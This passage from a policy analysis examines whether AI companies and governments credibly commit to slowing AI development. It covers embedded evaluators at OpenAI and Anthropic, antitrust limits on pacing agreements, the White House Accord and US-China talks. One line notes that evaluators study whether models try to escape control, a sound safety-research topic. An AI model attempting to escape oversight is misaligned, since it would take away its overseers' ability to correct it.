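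Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR had begun to receive this access by October 15. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies have given outside evaluators access, but OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They can speak freely only to employees on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other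 employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives readers some protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

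Employees may also be wary of talking. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is correct, the firings give other employees a reason to say less.

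Anthropic's record is better but also mixed. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". On October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

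OpenAI's quick promise shows that one company's offer can draw a similar offer from a rival. The slower and narrower delivery shows that a company can match a rival's promise without matching its behavior. Admitting evaluators also reduces a company's secrecy but barely slows it down, so it provides little evidence about whether companies would match each other's delays.

OpenAI's evaluators also don't check whether the company is secretly speeding up, which is what a rival would most need to know before slowing down. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo is studying whether models try to escape control, and Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

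METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, mainly to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. But METR could still publish its estimate of the speed of Anthropic's AI R&D, which is the kind of narrow answer needed for verification.

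In early 2026, four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If METR measured each company's pace in the same way and published the results together, each could see whether the others had slowed. So far, METR has published such measurements only for Anthropic.

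### Slowing down together

Huamani reports that in July 2026, senior employees at several AI companies asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. In their letter, known as "Pacing the Frontier", they said they wanted collective action because of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The letter can't show whether the signers' companies face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, because the signers would prefer mutual restraint in either. Employees also can't commit their companies to holding back once rivals have slowed down, and no company has yet faced that choice.

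American competition law makes it harder for companies to give one another the assurance they need. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they automatically condemn one whose only purpose is to restrict output. If a court treated a pacing agreement that way, a safety justification would probably not save it. The law firm cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

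The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested in safety research together but set their own development timelines. This is prudent advice, but a company that can't discuss timelines learns little about whether its rivals will slow down. The subscribers who sued over the September statements say they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Slowing down unilaterally therefore carries the least legal risk, but Anthropic stopped promising to do so in February.

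Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep out new competitors. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

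David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement preventing a catastrophe increases output and protects competition. Whether pacing AI development would protect incumbents depends largely on the terms. A limit on the most capable systems would bind the leading companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up, while expensive requirements for every company would favor the leaders. Outside audits costing $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.04 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Companies could answer much of the criticism by proposing limits that apply only to the most capable systems and letting an independent body set them.

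Existing antitrust law may leave some room for AI companies to cooperate. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department can also review a specific plan in advance, but its approval wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks is a useful model for exchanging warnings about dangerous AI behavior, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI.

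### What governments have agreed to

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 calls for companies to use independent auditors, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for those that ignore it. It doesn't call for a slowdown, which may explain why Nvidia signed it even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed Amodei's call for one. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord has probably encouraged OpenAI to follow through on evaluators, since OpenAI cited it when announcing them.

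Trump has been clear that he doesn't want AI development to slow down. At the November summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he admitted it had some bad elements. He has also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration therefore seems to share some of Beijing's concerns about accidents, but not a wish for mutual restraint.

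In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what Trump's officials call superintelligence, a term they use for AI in general. The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That month Bessent said that work had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But he said the governments were still setting up the emergency channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

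Trump and Xi then discussed AI in person on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. It is unclear whether this meeting counts as the promised exchange. Their agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions didn't appear in any written statement, so the public knows about it mainly from Bessent's description. An unwritten agreement is easy to reinterpret, and neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

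The companies' plans also leave out Chinese developers. All the executives who endorsed Amodei's proposal in September run American-based companies or divisions of them. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. American companies could still face a race with China even if they keep all their promises to one another.

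### How strong the commitments are

The next table compares the main commitments.

| Commitment | Can outsiders see a breach? | Main cost of breaking it | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Partly, because Anthropic judges its own thresholds | Reputation | Yes, on how far ahead Anthropic is |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No, because it requires no specific action | Very little | Yes, on governments and rivals |
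| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if evaluators report limits on their access | Public criticism | No, although OpenAI followed Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Mostly from its own reports | Another accident or lawsuit | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Possibly, if evaluators can confirm it | Credibility with rivals | Not formally |
| White House Accord | Partly, because companies choose the auditors | Goodwill in Washington | No |
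| US and China dialogue | Meetings are visible, but restraint is not | Some diplomatic embarrassment | Yes, on the other government |

The commitments that outsiders can check most easily, such as admitting evaluators or holding meetings, don't require anyone to develop AI more slowly. The pauses and the delay do require this, but outsiders have to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts of them. None of the seven commitments combines a real slowdown with independent verification and a penalty that a rival or court could impose.

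### What better evidence would look like

A pause after a public accident is weak evidence about a company's objectives because even a selfish company has good reasons to pause. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company wants mutual restraint. If such a company would pause after an accident 90 percent of the time, and one worried only about lawsuits would do so 70 percent of the time, seeing a pause should raise the observer's estimate only to 56 percent.

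Keeping to a delay after a rival released a better model would reveal much more about a company's motives. If a company that wanted restraint would do this 40 percent of the time, and a selfish one only 5 percent, an observer's estimate that the company wants restraint would rise from 50 to 89 percent. Anthropic could use its current delay as such a test by stating in advance what it won't train and when the delay will end, and letting METR confirm that it has kept its word.

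A rival's response would be just as informative. If OpenAI postponed a comparable training run without having had an accident of its own, and said it would resume if Anthropic did, that would be the first clear case of one company slowing down because another had. Evaluators would need to confirm that OpenAI had been ready to start the run, since a company can easily postpone a run it isn't yet able to start.

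The emergency channel between Washington and Beijing could provide similar evidence about governments. Either government could easily warn the other about an incident already in the news, but reporting a serious failure the other would not have discovered would expose a weakness to a rival. A government would have little reason to do that unless it thought sharing the information would make both countries safer.
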